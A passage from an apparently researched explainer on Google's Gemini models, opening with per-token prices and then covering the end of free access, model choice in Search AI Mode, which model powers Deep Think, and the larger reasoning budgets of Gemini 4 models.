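|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | 16.5 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, preview | $2 | $12 | 26 cents |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 | 33 cents |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $20 | 44 cents |

These prices are per token, and the models may use very different amounts of reasoning on the same task. For example, Google warns developers moving from Argon to Carbon that Carbon can use more tokens on complex tasks, even though the two now cost the same per token.

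Gemini 3.1 Pro had also become harder to use without paying. Google ended free access to its Flash and Pro models on 9 October, according to *Google removes free access to Gemini Flash and Pro on October 9* (Moon, 2026). *Google Brings Gemini 4 Neon to Search AI Mode* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by early December, paying users of Google Search's AI Mode could choose among Hydrogen, Neon and Carbon. Releasebot's copy of the changelog from 27 October to 3 December has no entry announcing Gemini 3.1 Pro's general availability or withdrawal, so it was probably still a preview at the start of December.

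It is less clear which model Deep Think runs on now. In July, Google DeepMind still called the product "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think", and Google does not appear to have named a newer underlying model since. But Google could have changed the model without changing the name, as it did in February.

Meanwhile, Google has made more inference compute available outside Deep Think. Keverenge reports that Carbon uses extra tokens to explore a problem and check its work, and Google marketed Deep Think largely for doing the same. Hydrogen and Neon have a fourth thinking level, "xhigh", above the three that Gemini 3.1 Pro offered. Neon can produce up to a million tokens in one response, about 15 times Gemini 3.1 Pro's limit. Developers can therefore pay for much longer reasoning from a Gemini 4 model, at a published price per token and without applying for access to Deep Think.
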